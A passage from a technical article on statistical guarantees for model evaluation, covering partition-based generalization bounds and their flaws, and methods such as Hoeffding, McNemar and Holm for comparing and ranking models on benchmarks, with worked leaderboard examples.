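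A direct interval for $R$ works better for a small pool. If the evaluator scores all 500 questions and the model gets 450 right, the exact binomial interval is 5.5 points wide, less than half the width that the correction alone would add. For a curated benchmark, only the betting interval for the pool's average keeps its guarantee.

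## Partition bounds computed from training data

All the bounds so far need test inputs that weren't used to build the model. Labelling new inputs can be expensive, and a developer usually already has a much larger labelled set, the training set. Several researchers have therefore tried to bound a model's error on new inputs using its error on the training set. Hoeffding's inequality can't do this by itself, because training fits the model to the training examples. The model's scores on those examples are therefore not independent draws whose expected value is its average score on new inputs.

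In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. An Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. Someone who treated the training images as a test set would conclude from Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below 0.6%, when it was about 90%.

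With the true labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and 85.75% on test images. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network from a class too simple to memorise would have had a high training error on the random labels. A useful bound for networks that can memorise needs information about the model beyond its training error.

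### Limiting the variation within cells

In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) divide all possible examples, each an input with its correct label, into $K$ cells without looking at the training set. They call a training method $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust if the trained model's loss on any training example differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from its loss on every possible example in the same cell.

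Let $\hat E$ be the model's average loss on its $n$ training examples and $E$ its expected loss on new ones, with all losses between 0 and 1. Xu and Mannor proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|E - \hat E| \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof splits the difference into two sums. If $E_k$ is the expected loss in cell $k$ and $\hat E_k$ is the average training loss there, then

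$$E - \hat E = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - \frac{n_k}{n}\right)E_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\left(E_k - \hat E_k\right).$$

The first sum arises because the training set contains too many examples from some cells and too few from others. It is at most the total error in the cell shares, which the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality bounds by the square-root term in the theorem. This step holds no matter how the model depends on the training set, because the inequality covers all possible cell losses at once. The robustness condition bounds the second sum by $\varepsilon$.

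Some classifiers meet the condition with $\varepsilon = 0$. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, there are two classes, and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within 0.05 of each training input. Xu and Mannor's partition then has $K = 40$ cells, because it divides the inputs into 20 intervals of length 0.05 and splits each interval by correct label. With 10,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the true error is within 7.8 percentage points of the training error. A developer who learns the margin of 0.05 only after training needs a union bound over all possible values of $K$, which raises the gap to 8.7 points. In ten dimensions, the same construction with cubes needs about 20 trillion cells, so the bound is vacuous.

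If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, $\varepsilon$ is at most $L$ times the largest cell diameter, as in the correction for untested inputs.

### Counting only the cells that contain training examples

Most of those 20 trillion cells would contain no training examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues used this to replace the square root in Xu and Mannor's bound with a term that depends mainly on $T$, the number of cells with at least one training example. For losses between 0 and 1, the new term is

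$$(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}.$$

The main idea is to bound the total mass of the empty cells without examining them one by one. The other cells contain the whole training set. If the true masses of these cells add up to at least $1-c$, the empty cells have a total mass of at most $c$, however many there are.

Suppose the partition has a million cells and the 1,281,167 training examples occupy only 100 of them. At $\delta = 0.05$, the new term is 9.2 points, while Xu and Mannor's is 104 points, which is vacuous.

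But the new term has larger constants, so it is smaller only if very few cells contain examples. In one of Kawaguchi and colleagues' experiments, about 60,000 images fell into fewer than 30 of 100 cells. They describe their bound as significantly tighter in this experiment, but for pass/fail losses their term is 16.4 points with 30 non-empty cells, and Xu and Mannor's is 4.9 points. The new term would be smaller only if all the images fell into one or two cells.

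The number of cells can still matter through the logarithm. Each MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so dividing every pixel's range into ten gives $10^{784}$ cells. The logarithm is then about 1,800, and with 60,000 images the term exceeds 100 points if more than three cells contain images.

### Why one wrong answer can make the bound vacuous

Kawaguchi and colleagues left $\varepsilon$ unchanged. Two pass/fail losses are either equal or differ by 1, so if a model gets one training image wrong and could get at least one other image in the same cell right, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) proves that this happens even to the best possible classifier when the classes overlap, meaning that similar inputs can have different correct labels.

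Three versions of the bound replace $\varepsilon$ with quantities that vary from cell to cell. The first takes the largest difference in each cell and averages it over the cells, weighted by $n_k/n$. The second uses the average difference in each cell instead of the largest. The third, which is the tightest, drops the training error and averages the expected losses $E_k$. All three are valid for any trained model, because the only random quantities to control are the cell counts.

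Than and colleagues tested the bounds on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 10,000 cells and 99% confidence. The table gives their results for ResNet50 V1, which has a test error of 23.9%.

| How the bound treats variation within cells | Bound on the error of ResNet50 V1 |
|---|---|
| Largest difference in any cell | 143.1% |
| Largest difference in each cell, averaged over cells | 143.0% |
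| Average difference in each cell, averaged over cells | 74.3% |
| Expected loss in each cell, instead of training error | 54.6% |

Averaging the largest differences barely tightens the bounds, because nearly every cell with training images contains both right and wrong answers. About 30 points of each bound come from uncertainty about the cell masses.

These within-cell quantities all depend on the model's losses on new images, so they can't be computed from the training set. Than and colleagues approximated them with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, an average of five per cell, so the figures in the table are estimates of the bounds.

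### A bound with no within-cell term

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a bound that a developer could calculate exactly from the training set. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

$$E \le \hat E + \sqrt{\hat u\,\alpha\ln\gamma} + g,$$

where

$$\hat u = \frac{\gamma}{2n} + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{n_k}{n}\right)^2 + \gamma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

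and

$$g = \frac{(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\ln(4K/\delta)}}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{n_k} + \frac{4T\ln(4K/\delta)}{n}.$$

The stated failure probability is $\gamma^{-\alpha} + \delta$. Than and Phan set $\alpha = 100$, $\gamma = 1.033$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$.

The sum of squared shares in $\hat u$ also appears in Hoeffding's formula for questions that share a passage. With this sum, all the examples in a cell count as one draw, so 200 equal cells count as only 200 draws. The last part of $\hat u$ allows for differences between the true cell masses and the observed shares. The term $g$, a version of Kawaguchi and colleagues' term, covers the effect of those differences on the average loss.

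With 200 equally full cells and ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, the square root adds about 15 points and $g$ about 11. More images would reduce $g$ towards zero, but the square root can't fall below 9.3 points while $K$ stays at 200. Than and Phan suggest increasing $K$ with the sample size, but the added terms then shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ at best, so halving them takes 16 times as many examples.

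### The test on 30 ImageNet models

Than and Phan computed the bound for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million parameters, using partitions of 200 cells. In each partition, an image belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. They chose the centres in three ways: at random in the space of pixel values, at random in the feature space of ResNet-18, a smaller network, and by clustering the validation images. For ResNet50 V1, these partitions gave bounds of 49.8%, 45.1% and 39.6%, respectively.

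All three figures are below 100%, which few earlier bounds had achieved for networks of this size. The bounds are much looser on smaller datasets. A logistic regression trained on about 80,000 examples to sort news articles by topic had a bound of 81.3% and a test error of 2.5%.

Only $\hat E$ in the formula depends on the model, so for a given partition and training set, the bound is the training error plus a constant that is the same for every model. With the random partition, this constant is 36.7 points.

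| Model | Training error | Test error | Bound with the random partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1% |
| RegNet Y 128GF e2e | 5.6% | 11.8% | 42.2% |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% |
| ViT B 16 linear | 15.0% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| VGG13 BN | 19.2% | 28.4% | 55.9% |

ViT L 16 V1 has the lowest bound of the 30 models, but 18 others have a lower test error. Someone who chose a model by its bound would pick ViT L 16 V1 over RegNet Y 128GF e2e, which makes little more than half as many errors on test images. Than and Phan report that training error and the bound both have a correlation of 0.79 with test error, which confirms that the bound adds no information for ranking models.

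They also derived a version that keeps the cell losses $E_k$ and suggested using it to compare models. The correlation with test error was 0.99 when they estimated the added terms from validation images, and again 0.79 when they estimated them from the training images. The predictive power therefore comes from the held-out labels, which is unsurprising because test error is itself a weighted average of the $E_k$.

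### Memorisation breaks the guarantee

Than and Phan's theorem can't be right, because it assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, and allows the model to depend on the training set in any way. A counterexample is a model that stores every training image with its label and gives a wrong answer for any other image. Its training error is zero, so the random partition gives a bound of 36.7%, but its error on new images is practically 100%. This would happen for almost every training set, so the bound's failure probability is close to 1 instead of 0.05.

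Real networks can behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues also trained an Inception network on ImageNet with random labels, and it learned 95.2% of them. Changing the labels doesn't move any image to another cell, so the random partition would still add about 36.7 points to the 4.8% training error, for a bound of 41.5%. The true error is 99.9%, because the 1,000 random labels are equally likely.

The proof mishandles the second sum in Xu and Mannor's decomposition, the difference between expected and training losses within cells. Than and Phan condition on the trained model and then treat the training examples in each cell as fresh draws with expected loss $E_k$. But the examples are not fresh draws once we condition on the model that was trained on them. For the model that stores its training set, their average loss is zero in every cell, whatever $E_k$ is. The same mistake invalidates an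 interval for the best of 100 models when the evaluator used the test set to choose that model.

The argument works for a model chosen independently of the examples, but a partition is then unnecessary because Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a one-sided margin of 0.1 points for 1,281,167 independent images. For a model trained on the examples, the developer could restore the guarantee by adding back a term for variation within cells. In Than and colleagues' test of ResNet50 V1, the average of the largest differences was about 100 points, so the corrected bound would be vacuous.

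All 30 models have test errors below their bounds, but this is weak evidence for the theorem. These networks learned from correct labels, and their training errors were within 17 points of their test errors. Each bound is at least 26 points above the training error, so it also exceeds the test error.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a better formula can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a model learns to sort a collection of images into two classes after seeing half of them. If all the labels follow the rule the model learned, its error over the whole collection is zero. If the labels of the unseen half are random, the model gets about half of those wrong, and its error over the whole collection is about 25%. The training set and the trained model can be identical in both cases, so any estimate based only on them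 must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one case.

A bound that is valid in both cases must therefore be loose in the first. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound can be reliably tight for such flexible models only with an explicit assumption about the data or the training method. They showed that knowing the training method isn't enough by itself, because if a method learns certain families of rules well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for every distribution. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far these results apply to published bounds for neural networks.

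### Is a partition based on ResNet-18 independent?

Even a correct bound of this kind needs a partition that doesn't depend on the training set. Than and Phan state this requirement. Random centres in pixel space satisfy it, as do centres from clustering the validation images if those images are a separate sample. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that the partition may also depend on unlabelled images, if those images are separate from the labelled ones used in the bound.

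The partition based on ResNet-18 features is doubtful. PyTorch's standard pretrained ResNet-18 was trained on the same 1,281,167 ImageNet images and their labels. If Than and Phan used that network, the borders of the cells depend on the training set. The network may place training images in different parts of its feature space from new images of the same kind. The cell shares in the training set could then be biased estimates of the true masses, and the inequalities for the counts would not apply.

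With only 200 cells the bias may well be small, and a developer could check by comparing the cell shares of training and validation images. To keep the guarantee for the counts, the developer could use features from a network trained on other data. The choice of partition affects the size of the bound, since the ResNet-18 partition adds 32.0 points and random centres in pixel space add 36.7.

### Using the held-out images directly

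ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have labels, so a developer can apply Hoeffding's inequality to them directly. The half-width at 95% confidence is 0.6 percentage points, which gives an interval of 23.3% to 24.5% for the error of ResNet50 V1. Than and Phan's lowest upper bound for this model is 39.6%. Hoeffding's inequality would typically give an upper limit that low from a random sample of 61 held-out images.

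Scoring the validation set also takes less time. Than and Phan needed 58 hours on one GPU to compute the training error of RegNet Y 128GF e2e. At the same speed, scoring the validation images would take a little over two hours.

A union bound covering all 30 models at once raises the half-width to 0.8 points. The guarantee requires that nobody used the validation images to design or select these models, but researchers have compared ImageNet models on them for years. A developer worried about this could collect and label 2,000 new photographs of the same kind, which would give a half-width of 3.0 points for one model.

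## Comparing two or more models

People usually use benchmark scores to choose between models, but separate bounds on each model's expected score are a poor guide to that choice. Ranking ImageNet networks by their partition bounds puts some of them in the wrong order. Directly bounding the difference between two models' expected scores is better.

Suppose model A answers 81% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 79% of the same questions correctly. Only A is right on 60 questions, and only B is right on 40. The paired difference on a question is A's score minus B's, so it equals 1 on those 60 questions, −1 on those 40 and 0 on the other 900, and its average is 0.02, the 2-point gap in accuracy.

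### Four intervals for one gap

The crudest method needs only the two published averages. The evaluator gives each model a Hoeffding interval with half of the failure probability, and calls A better if its interval lies entirely above B's. The half-width for the gap is the sum of the two half-widths, $\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)/n}$. Reducing it to 2 points at $\delta = 0.05$ takes about 21,900 questions.

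Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the paired differences means making one claim instead of two. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so the half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

and a half-width of 2 points takes about 18,400 questions. The saving is small because the formula has to allow for two models that disagree on every question. Using different questions for each model rules out that case, and the half-width falls to $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ with $n$ questions per model. So this is one of the few methods that does worse when the models share their questions.

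The empirical Bernstein bound does benefit from sharing. For pass/fail scores, the variance of the paired difference is the disagreement rate minus the square of the gap. Here it is 0.0996, about a tenth of the largest possible value. The differences have a range of 2, which doubles the bound's fixed term:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{14\ln(4/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The paired normal interval, $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, is the narrowest of the four, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

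| Method | Half-width at 2,000 questions | Questions for a half-width of 2 points | Guaranteed at every $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate Hoeffding intervals | 6.6 points | 21,900 | Yes |
| Hoeffding on paired differences | 6.1 points | 18,400 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein on paired differences | 3.1 points | 4,000 | Yes |
| Paired normal interval | 1.4 points | 960 | No |

The last two rows depend on the disagreement rate of 10%. Miller expresses the same dependence through the correlation between the two models' question scores:

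$$SE_{A-B}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B.$$

Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. For models that score 81% and 79%, disagreement on 10% of questions corresponds to a correlation of 0.69, near the top of that range. A correlation of 0.3 would mean disagreement on about 22% of questions, and the paired normal interval would need 2,150 questions instead of 960.

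Arawjo warns that checking whether two models' error bars overlap, as many readers do, doesn't show whether the models differ. With 1,000 questions, the separate normal intervals for A and B are roughly 79% to 83% and 76% to 82%, which overlap a good deal. But the paired normal interval for the gap runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points, which just excludes zero.

### McNemar's test

For pass/fail scores, an evaluator can also get a finite-sample guarantee from a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. If the models have equal expected scores, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test computes the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For a split of 60 to 40, this chance (the p-value) is 5.7%, so the difference is not quite significant at the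 usual 5% level, though it barely was with the normal interval. With twice as many questions and a split of 120 to 80, the p-value is 0.6%.

The exact test is therefore much more sensitive than the other guaranteed methods. With 2,000 questions, it detects a 2-point gap that neither Hoeffding nor empirical Bernstein can detect. It shows which model is better but gives no interval for the size of the gap.

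The test also cannot detect small gaps on a small benchmark. Five disagreements that all favour A give a p-value of 6.25%, and six give 3.1%. To be significant at the 5% level, a model's lead must therefore be at least six questions, however rarely the two models disagree. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this is a gap of at least 3.0 percentage points.

The choice of method can determine whether the interval for a difference between models includes zero. In Miller's example of two invented models, Galleon scores 65.5% on 5,000 MATH problems and Dreadnought scores 63.0%, with a correlation of 0.5. The paired normal interval for the 2.5-point gap is 1.2 to 3.8 points. The empirical Bernstein interval has a half-width of 2.4 points and barely excludes zero, while the paired Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 3.8 points and includes it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems,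 Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points, but even the normal interval includes zero, and Hoeffding's half-width is 21 points.

### How many questions to plan for

A half-width of 2 points isn't enough to detect a true gap of 2 points reliably. With 960 questions, the observed gap will be below 2 points about half of the time, and the evaluator will then miss the real difference because the interval includes zero.

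Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. For a true gap $g$, a variance $\sigma^2$ of the paired differences, 95% confidence and 80% power, the required number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{g^2}.$$

For a 2-point gap and 10% disagreement, this gives about 1,950 questions at 80% power and about 2,600 at 90%. With the paired Hoeffding interval, 80% power requires about 22,200 questions. That is only a fifth more than the 18,400 needed to bring the interval's half-width down to 2 points, because the observed gap varies far less than the interval allows for.

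Repeated attempts can help more in a comparison than for a single score. The same questions are often hard for each model, so pairing removes much of the variation between questions but leaves the randomness of the answers, which repeated attempts reduce. In Miller's example, two models each have success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 over 198 questions, and those chances have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from about 13 points to about 7.5, while the Hoeffding half-width stays at 19.3 points.

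### A hundred models

A leaderboard with 100 models contains 4,950 pairs. If the evaluator wants 95% confidence that all the comparisons are right, a union bound allows each pair a failure probability of about 0.00001.

| Method | Questions for a half-width of 2 points on all 4,950 pairs |
|---|---|
| Separate Hoeffding intervals | 41,500 |
| Hoeffding on paired differences | 61,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein on paired differences, 10% disagreement | 11,700 |
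| Paired normal intervals, 10% disagreement | 4,900 |

Paired Hoeffding is the worst method for comparing every pair among 100 models, because its union bound must cover all 4,950 pairs. With separate intervals, the union bound covers only 100 claims, since if all the intervals are true, every conclusion drawn from comparing them is also true. Paired Hoeffding needs fewer questions than separate intervals only when there are two models. With three, both methods need the same number.

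Without a correction, false differences appear even among equally good models. Suppose 100 such models each answer the same 2,000 questions, and any two of them disagree on 10%. The best will typically score about 2.5 points more than the worst. The paired normal half-width for a single pair is 1.4 points, so someone who picked out those two models would nearly always conclude, wrongly, that one is better. The corrected half-width for all pairs is 3.1 points.

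The union bound gives wider intervals than necessary here, because comparisons that share questions and models are strongly dependent. Holm's procedure is less conservative and is valid under any dependence. It sorts the $K$ p-values and compares the smallest with $\delta/K$, the next with $\delta/(K-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With $\delta = 0.05$ and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass, while only the first would pass under the union bound.

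An evaluator who only wants to find the best model can make fewer comparisons. The evaluator removes every model that trails another by a significant margin, using a one-sided test with failure probability $\delta/99$. The truly best model is subject to only 99 such tests, so it remains with at least 95% probability. If only one model remains, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it is the best. In the example with 2,000 questions, the required margin is about 2.3 points instead of 3.1.

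When an evaluator uses the same scores to pick the best model and to measure its lead, the measured lead is likely to be too large. To estimate the lead more accurately, the evaluator should compare the top two models again on fresh questions.

### Intervals for ranks

Leaderboard readers often care more about a model's rank than its score. Several papers from 2026 turn pairwise comparisons into intervals for ranks. If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 8 are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 7.

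*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this is valid. If every pairwise interval contains its true value, every rank interval must contain the true rank. The paper's pairwise intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same counting to one kind of prompt at a time, and calls a pair of models unresolved if its interval contains zero. An evaluator who wants a guarantee at every sample size could count the results of exact McNemar tests instead.

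Counting doesn't show which orders are possible. If the only clear result among four models is that A beats B, A's rank is between 1 and 3 and B's is between 2 and 4. These intervals alone allow B to be second and A third, even though A beats B. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) keep this information in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment* by drawing a graph of all the orders the data allow.

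Rank intervals can be valid for one model at a time or for all models simultaneously. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) notes that only simultaneous intervals, which are wider, stay valid when a reader picks models after seeing the results.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses paired t-tests and Holm's procedure to compute the narrower kind of interval. In its simulations, when some models were tied, these intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time, compared with 66% for bootstrap intervals. Resampling the scores rarely reproduces an exact tie, so the bootstrap treats small chance differences as real.

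They then ranked 15 language models in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, averaging the score on each question over 100 versions of the prompt. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the intervals didn't separate any of them.

Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a model's rank in an untested subject. They take quantiles of the limits from the tested subjects, but they set the error rates so high that the guaranteed coverage is only 45%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage would require an interval from the lowest limit in any tested subject to the highest, which would do little to narrow down the rank of most models.

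### Comparing until the answer is clear

All these methods use as many questions on an obvious difference as on a subtle one. With betting, the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests where people choose between two models' responses. One gambler bets that the first model wins more than half of the judgments, and another bets that the second does. The comparison ends when either gambler has turned one unit into 20, which keeps the chance of naming the worse model to at most 5%.

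The expected number of judgments depends on how one-sided the preferences are. With a well-chosen stake, it is roughly

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mu\ln(2\mu) + (1-\mu)\ln(2(1-\mu))},$$

where $\mu$ is the better model's win rate. This is about 150 judgments at a win rate of 60%, 600 at 55% and 3,700 at 52%. If the models are exactly equal, either gambler might reach 20 units by luck, so the threshold must be 40 to keep the chance of naming any winner below 5%.

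The same bets work on benchmark questions if the gamblers ignore the questions on which the models agree. In the example with A and B, A wins 60% of the disagreements. Reaching 40 units takes about 180 disagreements, or roughly 1,800 questions, which is close to the 1,950 that a fixed-size test with 80% power needs. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the gap beforehand, although in practice learning the right stake takes some extra questions.

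Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, and reweight the results so that the target win rate stays the same. The gain depends on how much the prompts differ. If there are two equally common prompts, and people prefer the better model 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other, ideal selection reduces the expected number of judgments only from about 23 to 21. In practice, a language model predicts the preferences. As in CELEUS, bad predictions make the test slower but not invalid.

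To rank many models, they run these comparisons inside a sorting algorithm, which skips most pairs. Their rankings needed 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. But the 5% limit applies to each comparison, not to the whole ranking. Sorting 100 models takes roughly 600 comparisons, so an average of up to 30 could be wrong. A union bound over 600 comparisons would raise the threshold from 20 units to 12,000, so each comparison would need about three times as many judgments. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues instead divide the error budget according to how much each mistake would harm the ranking and how much evaluation it would take to avoid.

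Sorting also requires deciding which of two practically equal models is better, which can take a lot of data. A 2026 method by Gu and colleagues gives only a partial order, which seems a more sensible goal when the scores on a leaderboard are close.

### Comparing models cell by cell

A claim that one model is better at chemistry and another at law requires a comparison in each cell. With 20 cells of 100 questions, the simultaneous half-width from paired Hoeffding is

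$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2 \times 20/0.05)}{100}},$$

or 37 points. Empirical Bernstein is worse at this size, with 47 points for 10% disagreement, because its fixed term alone is 35. The exact McNemar test at $\delta/20$ requires a lead of at least ten questions. If the models disagree on ten questions in a cell, one of them has to win all ten.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, for example, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. GDPx is a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field if they are divided evenly. With pass/fail scores, the exact test could confirm a lead in one field only if it were at least six tasks (32 points), or nine tasks (48 points) after a correction for 11 fields.

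### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026 the two leading models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* scores Fable at 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5 points more than its predecessor's 57, or 62.

The index is a weighted average of nine tests, so the formula for weighted cells applies, with twice the range for paired differences. When it announced the current version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the sizes of three tests. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions and a weight of 10%. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for agents, has 70 and a weight of 15%. The hard subset of the physics test CritPt v2 has 40 and a weight of 10%. These three tests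 alone give a half-width of

$$\sqrt{2\ln 40\left(\frac{0.10^2}{1000} + \frac{0.15^2}{70} + \frac{0.10^2}{40}\right)},$$

or 6.5 points. So even if the other six tests had unlimited questions, Hoeffding's inequality could not confirm Fable's 3-point lead. A paired normal interval might, but only if the models disagreed on less than about 40% of the questions in the three small tests and the other six added almost no error.

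Fable leads Astra on HLE-Diamond and CritPt, and OpenAI leads on Terminal-Bench-Science. The next table gives the lead, in points, that each method would need to separate two models on these benchmarks. The last column gives the smallest lead that could pass the exact test if each model attempts each question once.

| Test | Separate Hoeffding | Paired Hoeffding | Paired normal, 10% disagreement | Paired normal, 30% disagreement | Exact McNemar, minimum |
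|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 9.4 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 35.4 | 32.5 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 8.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 46.8 | 42.9 | 9.8 | 17.0 | 15.0 |

Where the normal figure is below the exact minimum, the normal interval is unreliable because it rests on only a handful of disagreements.

Astra leads Fable by 79 to 75 on AA-Robotics, which tests how well models plan and act in the physical world. Distinguishing a 4-point gap from zero would take about 4,600 independent tasks with the paired Hoeffding interval, or about 240 with the paired normal interval if the models disagree on 10% of tasks.

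On AA-3D, people vote on interactive scenes that the models build. Astra's rating is 1,318, 47 points above Fable's. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives Fable's 95% interval as 1,246 to 1,297. If Astra's interval is equally wide and the errors are independent, the two intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is 11 to 83 points, which excludes zero. However, a 47-point lead corresponds to winning only about 57% of votes, and if the 55 tasks are independent draws, Hoeffding's half-width for that share is 18 percentage points. The votes may well show that people prefer Astra's scenes on these tasks, but they are weak evidence about other tasks.

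### What the averages can still show

A reader can't tell from the averages alone how often two models disagree. To compute a paired interval, the reader needs each model's result on each question, or at least the number of questions that only one of them got right. Outsiders often can't recreate these results, because 60% of the Intelligence Index uses private test sets or held-out answers.

The averages limit how often two models can disagree, and sometimes that limit is enough for the exact test to establish a difference. R&D World (2026) lists scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 therefore failed about 22 tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 57. The evidence for a difference is weakest if the models had no failures in common, so that 57 disagreements favor Mythos 5 and 22 favor Opus 4.8. Even then, the exact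 p-value is below 0.001. The exact test therefore favors Mythos 5 whatever the task-level results were, provided that each score comes from a single run. Paired Hoeffding can't confirm the 6.9-point gap because its half-width is 12.1 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, only two or three tasks behind Mythos 5, which is too close for the exact test to establish a difference.

The software company Vellum lists scores for the previous pair of rivals on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. These scores match 40 and 36 right answers out of 41, so the 10-point gap is probably a difference of four problems.

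| Comparison | Gap | Questions | Separate Hoeffding | Paired Hoeffding | Exact McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 over GPT-6 Astra, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 7.8 points | 2,500 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench-Science | 12.0 points | 70 | Fails | Fails | Survives only if they disagree on at most about 12 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 9.8 points | Probably 41 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
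| Mythos 5 over Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Verified | 6.9 points | 500 | Fails | Fails | Survives |

The second-smallest gap, on Humanity's Last Exam, is the only one that is statistically significant under every method, because that benchmark has many more questions than the others. The gap may still be partly due to wrong labels or differences in the tools and settings each company used.

A published standard error can partly replace the missing results. For Terminal-Bench-Science, Vellum quotes standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model from Anthropic's table. If GPT-6 Astra's is similar, the unpaired normal half-width for the gap is between 9.7 and 12.5 points, so the 12-point lead is borderline. But a single run on 70 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points at these scores, so the published standard errors must come from repeated attempts, and they may leave out the variation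 from the choice of tasks.

### Gaps that need nothing sharper

The simple bound is enough for large gaps on tests of moderate size. If two models differ by 20 points on 500 shared questions, the paired Hoeffding interval for the gap runs from 7.9 to 32.1 points. Separate intervals, which need only the averages, give 6.8 to 33.2. On a leaderboard with 100 models, separate intervals that hold simultaneously give a half-width of 18.2 points for the gap between any two models. This is less than 20 points, so a reader could pick out these two models after seeing all the scores and still be confident which is better.

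In R&D World's list, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Separate Hoeffding intervals can confirm a gap of that size with 187 independent tasks and don't require the task-level results.
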